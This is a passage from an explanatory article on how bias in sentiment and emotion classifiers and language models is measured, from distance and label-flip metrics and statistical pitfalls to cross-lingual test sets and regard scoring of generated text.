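where $S_{\text{female}}$ and $S_{\text{male}}$ are scores drawn at random from each group. For any threshold $\tau$, the expression inside the integral is the gap between the shares of each group's sentences that score above it. $W_1$ is the average of this gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If both groups have the same number of scores, there is an easier way to compute it: sort each group's scores from lowest to highest, match them in that order and take the mean absolute difference.

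In the example, $W_1$ is 0.02 for A and 0.085 for B. B's value is about half its mean absolute difference because pooling ignores which sentences are paired. The daughter's sentence about being discouraged scores 0.55, but the sorted lists match it with the son's 0.45 instead of the 0.35 of its paired sentence. When the groups have equal numbers of scores, $W_1$ is at least the absolute value of the mean signed difference and at most the mean absolute difference.

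Huang and colleagues needed a distance between distributions because they were testing text generators, which can continue the same prompt in many ways. They had the language model GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations of a prompt about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about one who is an accountant, and scored them all for sentiment. The baker's continuations were more positive, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13. Their individual fairness measure computes $W_1$ for each pair of prompts that differ only in the group, and averages the results. Their group fairness measure pools all the scores for a group and compares them with the pooled scores for everyone. For a system that gives each sentence one fixed score, the individual measure with one identity term per group is again the mean absolute difference.

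### Thresholds and changed labels

Many applications act on a label rather than a score. A company might count every review that scores above 0.5 as positive. With that threshold, A gives both sentences in each pair the same label, but B gives them different labels in three of the four pairs. B labels half of the sentences about the son and three quarters of those about the daughter as positive, even though its mean signed difference is zero.

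A label flips whenever the threshold lies between a pair's two scores, so A would also change a label at a threshold of 0.61, since it gives "has two children" 0.60 for the son and 0.62 for the daughter. If someone chose the threshold at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a flip in a given pair would equal its absolute difference. The mean absolute difference is therefore the average share of pairs that would flip, which is 2% for A and 17.5% for B. In practice, the number of flips depends on how many texts score close to the threshold. All of A's flips would favor daughters, while B's would favor sons in some pairs and daughters in others.

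Prabhakaran and colleagues measure flips with the label distance. Let $T$ be the set of texts labelled positive (or toxic) in their original form, and $T_n$ the set labelled that way after name $n$ goes in. The label distance is the average over all names of

$$1-\frac{|T\cap T_n|}{|T\cup T_n|}.$$

For B at a threshold of 0.5, only the "happy" sentence is positive in both versions, while all four are positive in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For A, the distance is 0.

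Their toxicity model had label distances between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. They read this as roughly meaning that changing a name could flip the label of 10% to 40% of comments labelled toxic. More exactly, 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic in at least one version were labelled toxic in only one. Names shifted the score more in comments with little other sign of toxicity (correlation −0.48), but the label distance was also high at high thresholds. One likely reason is that few comments score that high, so a few flips make up a large share of them.

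Some systems choose among several emotions rather than between positive and negative. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) examines systems that predict both an emotion and its intensity. If the intensities shift far enough, the predicted emotion changes, so the researchers measured both kinds of change.

### Three families of measures

Czarnowska and colleagues collected their 22 measures from 146 papers and showed that all of them have the same two ingredients. A scoring function $\phi$ turns a set of texts into a number (or a set of numbers), such as the average score or the error rate. A comparison function $d$ then measures how far apart the results are for different groups. What distinguishes the families is which groups $d$ compares. If $S^{t}$ is the set of test sentences for group $t$, $T$ is now the set of groups and $N$ is a number to divide by, the three families are

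$$\text{pairwise:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\{t,u\}\subset T} d\big(\phi(S^{t}),\phi(S^{u})\big),$$
$$\text{background:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\in T} d\big(\phi(\beta^{t}),\phi(S^{t})\big),$$
$$\text{multi-group:}\quad d\big(\phi(S^{t_1}),\phi(S^{t_2}),\ldots\big).$$

The background $\beta^{t}$ is whatever the tester treats as the norm for group $t$. It can be all the test sentences, the sentences about a privileged group, or the original text before the swap. These formulas are for group fairness. The counterfactual versions compare scores separately for each template or source sentence and then average the results.

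Suppose a system's average valence scores for three religious groups are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.40. A pairwise measure averages the gaps of 0.02, 0.18 and 0.20, which gives 0.13. A background measure that averages each group's distance from the overall mean of 0.53 gives 0.08. A multi-group measure such as the range gives 0.20. The average score difference used with the EEC is a pairwise measure. The counterfactual token fairness gap and score sensitivity are background measures, and score deviation and score range are multi-group measures.

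To see how much the choice matters, Czarnowska and colleagues trained two sentiment models based on RoBERTa on the valence tweets from the 2018 competition. One classified texts as positive or negative, with 90% accuracy, and the other added a neutral class, with 73% accuracy. They tested both models on gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability. Each attribute had 60 templates, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. Half were general ("I liked that [identity] writer") and half were specific to the attribute. Because the sentiment of each template was known, the researchers could count errors as well as compare scores.

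Most attributes showed some bias, with disability affected most and nationality least. But several choices changed the picture:

- **Which errors count.** Sentences that described someone as cisgender stood out clearly when the researchers compared how often the two-class model missed positive sentences. The comparison of how often it wrongly labelled a sentence positive showed nothing unusual. The model's different treatment of this group was confined to positive sentences, and a measure with a sign showed that it rated them as less positive than the others.
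- **What to divide by.** The two influential measures from Dixon and colleagues add up each group's deviation from the overall error rate without dividing by the number of groups. An attribute with thirteen groups, as disability had here, can therefore look worse than one with six just because the sum has more terms. Correcting this made the measured bias much lower.
- **Ratios or differences.** If a model misses 1% of positive sentences with men's names and 2% of those with women's, the ratio is 2 but the difference is a single percentage point. (These figures are invented.) The ratio made the bias between male and female names look large in the two-class model because both error rates were low.
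- **One number or one per group.** When a model treats only one group out of many differently, an average over all the groups dilutes the effect.
- **Labels or probabilities.** Measures based on the model's probabilities picked up differences too small to change any label. All six counterfactual measures in their collection use probabilities, while 13 of the 16 group measures use labels.

Czarnowska and colleagues advise against reporting every available measure. They suggest choosing measures based on the question being asked and the error that would do the most harm in the application. In sentiment analysis, labelling positive sentences about a group as negative may be worse than the reverse, because it can reinforce a negative stereotype. They also recommend using at least one measure based on labels and one based on probabilities.

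### Statistical significance and size

A significance test doesn't measure how large a difference is. Because *t* grows with the number of comparisons, a large enough test can make almost any difference significant. If a system's differences had the same standard deviation as A's but averaged only 0.002, *t* would be about 10 over 1,584 comparisons.

In experiments by Czarnowska and colleagues, nationality had the lowest bias values of the seven attributes, but its p-value with the three-class model was about 10⁻¹⁴. For male and female names, the p-value was 0.87 with the two-class model and 0.000003 with the three-class one.

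Dayanik, Vu and Padó (2022), in *Bias Identification and Attribution in NLP Models With Regression and Effect Sizes*, propose reporting how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The predictions of the 2018 submissions aren't public, so they built five systems of their own and trained them on the tweets scored for anger. They then ran the systems on EEC sentences with first names and fitted a regression for each template:

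$$\text{anger score} \sim \text{race} + \text{gender} + \text{age} + \text{frequency}.$$

Age is the typical age of people with that name, and frequency is an estimate of how common the name is in the text used to train the word embeddings. Both could affect a system's scores, and a t-test that compares two lists of names can't separate their effects from those of race or gender. Two of the four neural systems gave significantly lower anger scores to African American names, whereas most anger submissions in 2018 scored them higher. None of the four had a significant gender difference.

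The fifth system, a support vector machine, did show a significant gender difference (p < 0.001). The difference was only 0.003, yet gender explained 52% of the variation in the system's scores. In one of the neural systems, race made a larger difference, 0.010, but explained only 8% of the variation, because names also affected that system's scores in many other ways. Dayanik and colleagues describe such shares as a measure of practical impact. But a share of variance depends on how much else affects the scores, so a trivial difference can account for a large share when little else does. The average difference in scale points is easier to relate to a particular use of the system.

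### 1,584 comparisons from eleven templates

The t-test's p-values are valid only if each comparison is an independent piece of evidence. The 1,584 gender comparisons in the EEC are not independent, because the same eleven comparisons recur in each of 144 sentence frames. If a system scores "my mom" higher than "my dad" because of a quirk of the word "mom", that quirk affects 144 comparisons. Each emotion word also recurs in three or four templates.

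If a system always gives the same sentence the same score, there is no uncertainty to calculate in the average difference on the tested sentences. A significance test becomes useful when the tester wants to draw a conclusion about other sentences and other words for men and women. The relevant sample size is then the number of different templates and words tested.

A standard formula gives an idea of how much this matters. If comparisons come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two comparisons in the same group, the variance of the average is larger than the t-test assumes by a factor of

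$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If the eleven identity comparisons are treated as groups, $m$ is 144, and even if $\rho$ is only 0.1, the factor is 15.3. The 1,584 comparisons then carry as much information as about 104 independent ones, and *t* is about 3.9 times too large. The uncertainty would also have to be estimated from only eleven groups, which raises the *t* needed for significance at the corrected threshold of 0.05/438 from about 3.9 to about 6.

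Clustered standard errors correct for this by estimating uncertainty from the variation between groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced them to the evaluation of language models, where testers often cluster results because they sample several answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites that paper for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. The method is unreliable with very few groups, as with the eleven here. A simpler alternative is to average each identity comparison over all 144 frames and run the t-test on the eleven averages.

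The 144 race comparisons all average over the same names, so a tester can't tell from them how much the result depends on the choice of names. To find out, the tester would have to average each name's scores over all the frames and compare the two sets of twenty averages.

A mixed-effects model can handle several kinds of repetition at once. For template $t$, emotion word $e$ and identity comparison $p$, it could take the form

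$$\Delta_{tep}=\mu+a_t+b_e+c_p+\varepsilon_{tep}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference to be estimated. The random effects $a_t$, $b_e$ and $c_p$ allow the difference to vary across templates, emotion words and identity comparisons, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. The estimate of $\mu$ would be close to the ordinary average, but its margin of error would usually be wider. Many of the significant results from 2018 might no longer be significant under this analysis, but nobody outside the original study can check how many without the submissions' predictions.

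Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used mixed-effects models to test systems that predict missing words. They measured how strongly each system associated words for men and women with other words, and included random effects for the template and the word. When they reanalyzed an earlier test with 104 nouns such as "chef" and "victim", they found a significant difference of 0.40 in favor of men, close to the original 0.35. But gender explained only 6% of the variation, which they call a small bias. They count a system as unbiased if gender explains less than 1% of the variation, even when the difference is significant.

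Their random effects let some templates have higher scores than others for both genders. Subtracting one score from the other in an EEC pair already removes such an effect. The model also needs to let the gender difference vary between templates. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) does this for prompts that ask a language model to make decisions about people, for example on visas and loans. Its model includes a random effect for each type of decision and for its interaction with each demographic variable, so being older, for instance, can help with one type of decision and hurt with another.

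In real tests, results from repeated uses of the same text can be strongly correlated. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares how language models respond to a user's dialect and to an explicit statement of the user's background. In one of its analyses, differences between texts accounted for about 57% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, so treating repeated uses of the same text as independent would be a serious mistake there.

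### Intersecting groups

To look for biases specific to Black women, which the 2018 analysis could not show, Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, use a regression that includes race, gender and their combination. They apply it to the original EEC and to new versions in English, Spanish and Arabic. For sentence $i$ with score $Y_i$, the equation is

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1X_{1i}+\beta_2X_{2i}+\beta_3X_{1i}X_{2i}.$$

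With the original names, $X_1$ is 1 if the person is Black and 0 if white, and $X_2$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The product $X_1X_2$ is therefore 1 only for Black women. The equation gives each group an expected score:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | β₀ | β₀ + β₂ |
| Black | β₀ + β₁ | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ |

The interaction term, β₃, is the score difference between Black and white women minus the score difference between Black and white men. If it is zero, the effects of race and gender add up. Câmara and colleagues divide each coefficient by its standard error and use a t-test to decide whether it differs from zero.

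The researchers use beta regression, which assumes that scores follow a beta distribution and so keeps predictions between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary linear regression can predict scores outside that range. Beta regression usually models the log-odds of the average score, log(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)), instead of the average itself. The paper's equation omits this step, and the researchers describe the coefficients as changes in the prediction. If the software did use log-odds, a coefficient of 0.04 would mean a change of only about 0.01 for a score near 0.5.

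The interaction term is easy to misread. For one model's English anger scores, the coefficients were 0.014 for Black people, 0.018 for women and −0.015 for the interaction. These add up to 0.017, so the model rated Black women as angrier than white men and about as angry as white women. The interaction is negative because this total is smaller than the 0.032 from adding the race and gender coefficients alone, not because the model rated Black women as less angry than everyone else. Câmara and colleagues warn that the coefficients for race and gender may absorb some of the bias against Black women, so β₃ alone doesn't measure all of it.

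The equation also has no terms for templates or emotion words, so the large difference between a "furious" sentence and a "happy" one counts as noise, which can hide a small bias. Repeated uses of the same name still count as separate evidence. The results consist of 300 coefficients from five models, four emotions and five sets of sentences. The tables mark coefficients with p-values below 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Even if none of the models were biased, about 15 would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. Random effects in the regression would account for the repetition, and a correction like the one Kiritchenko and Mohammad used would adjust for the number of tests.

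## What have such tests found for other groups and other languages?

A tester can build counterfactual pairs for any group that a word or phrase can signal. Since 2018, researchers have done this for age, disability, occupation and nationality, and have translated the EEC templates into several languages. Some wrote new templates, while others put identity terms into real sentences from blogs, Reddit or Twitter.

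### Age

Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, collected 121 sentences from a blog community of older adults, each describing people as "old", "older" or "oldest". They made a second version of each with "young", "younger" or "youngest" and ran all 242 sentences through 15 sentiment tools. Each tool labelled a sentence negative, neutral or positive.

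Díaz and colleagues report that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to get a positive label. This figure strictly applies only to tools that use word lists and that their developers validated on text other than social media, because the regression lets the effect of age differ between types of tool. For tools that learned from example texts, the regression multiplies the factor of 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or practically no difference. When they analyzed the 15 tools one by one, only 4 were significantly more likely to label the "young" sentences positive.

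A second experiment used word embeddings to find "older" and "younger" relatives of 500 common adjectives. For "stubborn", one embedding gave "obstinate" as the older relative and "courageous" as the younger. The tools were somewhat more likely to label a sentence positive when it contained the younger adjective. But "courageous" is a more positive word than "obstinate", so the bias here lies in the embeddings rather than in the tools' scores.

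They also traced the bias in one classifier to its training data. They trained a simple model on more than a million tweets, then retrained it without the 13,781 tweets that contained "old" or "young". The average gap in the predicted probability of positive sentiment fell from 0.067 to 0.006. This is good evidence that those tweets caused the gap, but removing them is less impressive as a remedy, because the model considers only which words a text contains. Without examples of "old" and "young", it can barely distinguish the two versions.

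### Disability

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases, nearly all of them about disability. Guidelines from three US organizations recommend some of the phrases, such as "a blind person", and advise against others, such as "an invalid". On a Google sentiment model with scores from −1 to +1, the recommended phrases lowered the score by 0.04 on average and the discouraged ones by 0.06.

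The phrase "a person without a disability" also lowered the score, by 0.05. The average drop for phrases about disabled people may therefore have little to do with how the model treats them, since replacing a pronoun with a long phrase can have the same effect. Some phrases lowered the score much more, such as "an invalid", which lowered it by 0.27. Recommended wording didn't always have a smaller effect than offensive wording. "A person with Down's syndrome" lowered the score by 0.14, while an old slur for the same group lowered it by only 0.01, possibly because the model had few examples of the slur to learn from.

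Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, wrote ten templates, such as "I have a [group] friend", and produced a corpus of 1,920 sentences. For comparison, they included terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical", and five common adjectives ("good", "new", "great", "big" and "high"). The table shows how much each kind of term changed the average score compared with sentences that mentioned no group.

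| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday disability terms | Terms for people without disabilities | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all four tools are biased against disabled people. The evidence is strong for VADER and TextBlob, fairly strong for DistilBERT, and weak for Google's tool, where words like "new" and "big" lowered the score at least as much as disability terms did. VADER works from a word list, and the clinical terms include "depression" and "hearing loss", so its large drop probably comes from words that the list counts as negative in any context. TextBlob reacted to different words, scoring "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50 and "My neighbour is a tall person"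 at 0.

### Occupation

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, combined 20 pairs of nouns, such as "this girl" and "this boy", with 20 occupations to make 800 sentences of the form "This girl is a pilot". They trained three models on movie reviews and compared the average predicted probability of positive sentiment for the female and male sentences. A word-count model scored the female sentences 0.035 higher, and a neural network with word embeddings scored them 0.077 higher. BERT, a larger network first trained on a large amount of other text, scored the male sentences 0.040 higher. All three differences were statistically significant.

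The first two models followed their training data, in which phrases with female nouns were more positive on average (0.599) than phrases with male nouns (0.535). Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest that BERT's opposite result may come from its earlier training. One of the 20 noun pairs accounts for half of BERT's overall difference of 0.040, because BERT scored "spinster" 0.404 lower than "bachelor".

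To test whether BERT's gender difference depended on the occupation, the researchers replaced the occupation with "person". Female sentences then scored 0.039 higher than male ones. With "flight attendant", "bartender" and "clerk", they scored 0.116 to 0.132 lower. "Pilot" favored women most, so the model didn't simply score women lower in jobs that men usually do. Scores varied far more by occupation than by gender. BERT gave "scientist" an average of 0.99 and "truck driver" 0.34.

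### Nationality

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, used real tweets instead of templates. They used software to find people's names in 8,891 English tweets, then replaced each name with common names from 15 countries, making 50 versions per country. They tested widely downloaded classifiers for sentiment, emotion and hate speech. The table shows how the number of tweets with each label changed when the names were replaced, for four of the countries.

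| Names from | Negative | Positive | Anger | Optimism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | −4.6% | +2.7% | +0.6% | +23.5% |
| India | +7.9% | −4.4% | +8.7% | −6.1% | +10.0% |
| Turkey | +6.8% | −4.7% | +4.8% | −11.9% | +7.5% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | −5.2% | +60.3% | −33.2% | +2.0% |

Names from every country, including Britain and the United States, made the sentiment labels more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes think this is because the random replacement names fit the tweets less well than the originals. If so, comparing a country's results with those for the original tweets would exaggerate the bias, and comparing countries with each other is fairer. On that basis, Moroccan names had a large effect on anger but produced slightly fewer extra negative labels than British names. British names also led to the largest increase in hate-speech labels. Whether there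 appears to be bias against Moroccans therefore depends on which classifier is tested.

### What translation breaks

A direct translation of the EEC can fail to produce natural sentences or clean pairs. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, worked with native speakers to adapt it to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish. Once they had a process, translating took about four hours per language, but the process itself took about a week to develop. Here is one template in three languages:

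| Language | Template | Counterfactual pair |
|---|---|---|
| English | The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]. | The conversation with him/her was irritating. |
| German | Das Gespräch mit [person] war [emotion word]. | Das Gespräch mit ihm/ihr war irritierend. |
| Spanish | La conversación con [person] fue [emotion word]. | La conversación con él/ella fue irritante. |

German nouns and pronouns change form with grammatical case, so each template needs the right form of every identity term. "He" is *er* as the subject of a sentence but *ihm* after *mit* ("with"). Emotion words can also cause problems, as *irritierend* often means "confusing" rather than "annoying".

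Grammatical gender is a more serious problem because it can break the rule that only the identity term changes. In the Spanish template above, the emotion word agrees with *conversación*, so it stays the same. But in *Mi hijo se siente enojado* ("My son feels angry"), the emotion word agrees with the person, so the version for a daughter is *Mi hija se siente enojada*. In Arabic, the verb changes as well, so Câmara and colleagues wrote separate masculine and feminine versions of their templates.

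This seems to have affected their results. Their two simplest systems, one based on word counts and the other on word embeddings, showed almost no gender difference in English, with coefficients of at most 0.004. In Spanish, the same designs scored women higher on anger, with coefficients of 0.031 and 0.053. In Arabic, both gave women significantly lower scores on all four emotions, including joy and sadness. A word-count system treats *enojado* and *enojada* as unrelated words. If one form is rarer in the training tweets, the system will learn less about it and score the two sentences differently, even if it has learned nothing about women and men.

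Different emotions can also need different verbs. Spanish uses "to be" for some emotions, "to have" for others, and either for a few, as in *estoy enfadado* ("I am angry") and *tengo un enfado* (literally "I have an anger"), so a single template can't cover them all. Japanese required separate active and passive forms. The Chinese version replaced "found himself/herself in a situation" with a phrase meaning roughly "experienced a thing", because Chinese uses reflexive pronouns differently. This change happens to remove the second gender cue that complicates the English template.

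The translations by Câmara and colleagues are careful but contain slips. As printed, two of the Arabic templates already express an emotion before the tester adds one, the first through a word for shame and the second through a word for saddening events. The printed list of Spanish words for frightening situations has words such as *triste* ("sad") where the English list has "terrifying". These slips weaken any conclusion about a particular emotion, although both sentences in a pair share them.

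Name lists are harder to replace than sentences. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had no suitable list for Chinese, so they tested only gender in that language. For Spanish, they used names that social science research linked to migrants, and they acknowledge that these names also suggest social class. Câmara and colleagues took Arab men's names from a psychology study, but it had no women's names, so they took those from a baby-name website's list of popular names. Their list includes Maria and Mila, which are common far beyond the Arab world.

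The racial categories may not transfer to other languages. Instead of Black and white Americans, the Japanese test covers minorities such as Koreans, and the German test covers immigrant groups such as Turks. In both tests, the other sentence in each pair usually names no group, which could itself affect the score. Câmara and colleagues kept the American contrast between Latino and Anglo names in their Spanish corpus, and contrasted Arab with Anglo names in Arabic. They count Latinos and Arabs as the minority throughout, although Anglo names are usually the foreign ones for speakers of these languages.

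### Results in Spanish and Arabic

Câmara and colleagues made two English corpora of 8,640 sentences each, one with Latino names and one with Arab names, as well as a Spanish corpus of 8,460 sentences and an Arabic one of 8,040. The last two are smaller because some English emotion words share a translation. The researchers trained five systems in each language on tweets from the 2018 competition. Three used large networks pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained only a small network on top.

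The systems were not very accurate. Their correlations with human scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, well below those of the 2018 winning team. An Arabic system whose fear scores correlate at 0.11 with people's judgments barely measures fear, so differences between its scores are hard to interpret.

Statistically significant differences were most common for gender, then for race or ethnicity, and least common for the interaction between them. One English system rated sentences with Arab names as more fearful than those with Anglo names (coefficient 0.037), while its Arabic counterpart rated them as less fearful (−0.016). Both systems rated the sentences with Arab names as sadder. The reversal on fear could reflect attitudes in the English training text, or it could arise because Arab names are common in Arabic text and unusual in English.

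### Pretraining and transfer between languages

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested systems that predict a star rating from 1 to 5. They trained the systems on Amazon reviews, with the same number and mix of ratings in each language. They measured bias as the mean signed difference between the ratings predicted for the two groups.

In every language, word-count baselines had larger average biases than systems with pretrained networks. The bias did not always run in the expected direction, and systems often favored women over men. In German, when a sentence mentioned a minority instead of no particular group, the baseline often dropped from the highest rating to the lowest, while the pretrained system more often moved from neutral to negative. The pretrained system also made more errors in the opposite direction, which partly offset the others.

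Pretraining also made the systems more accurate. On the reviews, the baselines had F1 scores (a standard measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.38 to 0.53, and the full-sized pretrained systems had scores of 0.56 to 0.65. A more accurate system should rely less on irrelevant words, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining text is free of prejudice.

Many languages have too few labelled reviews to train a system. A common solution is to take a network pretrained on many languages, train it on English reviews and then apply it, without further training, to reviews in another language, such as Japanese. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, compared such systems with ones that used only the target language. The transferred systems usually had equal or greater bias, even though they were trained on about ten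 times as many reviews.

To find out why, the researchers built a third kind of system, with multilingual pretraining but reviews in the target language. In most cases, this system was already more biased than the single-language one, which meant the pretraining was responsible. In German, for example, multilingual pretraining greatly increased racial bias because the system often gave the lowest rating to sentences about minorities. But for Spanish migrant names and for gender in Chinese, most of the change came from the English reviews.

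The researchers had predicted that grammar would affect gender bias, and the results fit that prediction. Multilingual systems had more gender bias than single-language ones in English, Chinese and Japanese, where few words change with gender, and less in Spanish and German, where many do. In Japanese, the single-language systems showed almost no gender difference, while the multilingual ones showed a clear bias against men. The pattern held in all five languages, but five are too few to rule out other explanations.

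### Newer multilingual test sets

Of the newer test sets, the Slovenian corpus of 2026 follows the EEC most closely, and it includes a check on the names, which most translations lack. Other recent projects generate tests automatically on a larger scale. In *BTC-SAM* (2025), language models write the sentence pairs, which the researchers ran on 14 sentiment models and three large language models. The sentences are more varied than the EEC's but sometimes suit one group better than the other. For example, one pair that more than one sentiment model got wrong describes either a teenage or an elderly couple sitting on a porch with tea and classic music, in a scene from "a bygone era". *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) describes using language models to translate and paraphrase bias-test templates, including into Catalan, which has fewer language resources than Spanish or French. Paraphrasing before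 translating worked slightly better than the reverse.

Two neighboring projects test which of two sentences a language model assigns the higher probability, so their results are not sentiment scores. One, also titled *Bias Beyond English* (2025), uses Google Translate to translate 1,042 sentences about gender, race, nationality and religion into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai. The other, *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), deals with grammatical gender. It uses Google Translate to translate English sentences such as "I am emotional" twice, once as a man's words and once as a woman's. It keeps a gendered pair only if the translations differ by at most two letters in a single word.

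This produced 14,538 gendered pairs in 20 languages, and professional translators agreed with the gender labels in about 96% of a sample that also included gender-neutral sentences. However, the filter discards many sentences in Slavic languages, which often mark gender on several words. Sentiment researchers could use the same filter to avoid pairs in which the verb, the adjective and the identity term all change.

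### Conflicting directions

Results conflict most clearly on the original EEC sentences. Most submissions to the 2018 competition scored African American names higher on fear and sadness, but all three pretrained systems that Câmara and colleagues tested on the same sentences scored them lower on both. Those systems were trained on tweets from the same competition, so the difference must come mainly from the systems. The joy results are closer to the 2018 pattern, since two of the three systems scored African American names lower and the third showed no significant difference.

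On gender, most of the 2018 submissions with a significant difference on fear scored male sentences higher, but these three systems all scored female sentences higher. This result depends on the names used. For one of the systems, an English BERT model, the gender coefficient for fear, which compares white women with white men, was +0.026 on the original corpus and −0.020 on the corpus with Latino names. Both corpora used the same templates and emotion words, but the white names changed from ones such as Amanda and Adam to ones such as Jessica and Michael, which was enough to reverse the apparent bias.

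Results for race and migration are more consistent than those for gender when the system rates overall positivity (valence). In the companion study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, no system had an average bias against the privileged racial group in any language tested, whereas gender bias favored women in some cases and men in others. Most of the 2018 valence submissions also favored European American names.

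Chance in training may explain some of the disagreement. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained each system five times with different random starting points and found that bias varied substantially between runs, even when accuracy on reviews was stable. They therefore combined the five versions of each system by majority vote. Researchers who train each system only once can't know whether a second run would have shown the opposite bias.

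## How are large language models tested for sentiment and emotion bias?

Some researchers ask a large language model to score template sentences, as they would any other sentiment system; the Slovenian study did this. People also use these models to write text and to answer questions about how someone feels, and researchers test these uses too. To test writing, they have the model continue a sentence that mentions a person from a particular demographic group, and a separate classifier scores the continuation. To test answers about feelings, they ask the model which emotion, say, a man or a woman would feel in some situation.

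### Scoring what a model writes

The comparison of bakers and accountants described earlier is a test of the first kind. Huang and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of three attributes. Each template is the beginning of a sentence, which the model completes.

| Attribute | Example template | Words for the slot | Prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | My friend from [country] told me that | 10 | 100 |
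| Occupation | My friend is a/an [occupation], and we | 29 | 290 |
| Name | My best friend, [name], is a | 34 | 340 |

For each prefix, the model writes 1,000 continuations of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). It picks each token partly at random, so the continuations differ. A classifier gives every continuation a sentiment score between 0 and 1. The tester then calculates the Wasserstein distance between the sets of scores for two prefixes that differ only in the country, job or name (0.13 for the baker and the accountant).

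The researchers tested the largest version of GPT-2 and two models of their own, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on news articles. GPT-2 had the largest distances in most comparisons, which may reflect its training on web text. The results for countries exaggerate the typical difference because the researchers chose the ten countries by running a longer list through a model and keeping those that tended to produce the most positive or most negative text. The final list includes Denmark, Iceland, Syria and Libya.

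### Training a model towards equal sentiment

Huang and colleagues also tried to shrink the distances. Their first method trained a model to represent a prefix internally in almost the same way whichever country, job or name it contained. The second penalized only differences in the features that predict sentiment. Both methods reduced the distances but also made the continuations less relevant to the prefix.

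The researchers counted a continuation as relevant if its embedding was similar enough to that of the prefix. With the news model and the occupation templates, 17.9% of continuations were relevant before this extra training, compared with 5.9% after a strong version of the first method and 8.4% after a strong version of the second. With an even stronger version of the first method, the model wrote almost the same sentence about starting work as a sheriff and as a designer, and the sentence suited neither job.

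A model can therefore get a nearly perfect result by ignoring the word that the tester swaps. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, would not have revealed this. It measures how well a model predicts real text (lower is better), and it rose only from 17.9 to 18.5 when relevance fell to 5.9%. A tester who reports smaller distances should also report whether the text still fits the prompt.

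### Sentiment and regard

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the sentiment of a sentence from its regard, meaning how favorably it presents the person or group it mentions, because a model's continuation can be cheerful and still insult that person. In the paper's examples, XYZ stands for the person. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

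Their test used ten prefixes, five about respect (such as "XYZ was known for") and five about work (such as "XYZ worked as"). They replaced XYZ with "the woman", "the man", "the Black person", "the White person", "the gay person" or "the straight person". Two language models, a small version of GPT-2 and an older model from Google, generated the continuations.

The researchers then changed the word for the group back to XYZ in 360 continuations, so that it could not influence the ratings, and three people rated each continuation for sentiment and regard. On the 302 continuations they kept, the human ratings of sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 for the respect prefixes but only 0.70 for the work prefixes. Scores from VADER, the word-list tool, correlated with the human ratings of regard at 0.69 and 0.54 respectively. Sentences about work often use neutral wording, and a tool that looks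 for emotional words will not detect that people look down on some jobs. For example, two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict regard and used it to score 500 new continuations for each group and type of prefix. GPT-2's continuations were more negative about Black people than white people, and about gay people than straight people, with both types of prefix. For gender, they were more negative about men with the respect prefixes and about women with the work prefixes, where "prostitute" was a frequent continuation.

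The classifier learned from only 212 sentences, and its accuracy was a little under 80%. *BOLD* (2021), a larger set of prompts taken from Wikipedia, used the classifier only for gender and race because the classifier's training data covered so few groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* still used the regard classifier in 2026. It subtracted the score of a Wikipedia reference text from the score of the model's text to allow for topics that are negative in themselves. Newer models write very differently from GPT-2, so the classifier's accuracy in 2019 is weak evidence of how well it judges their text.

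### When the classifier itself is biased

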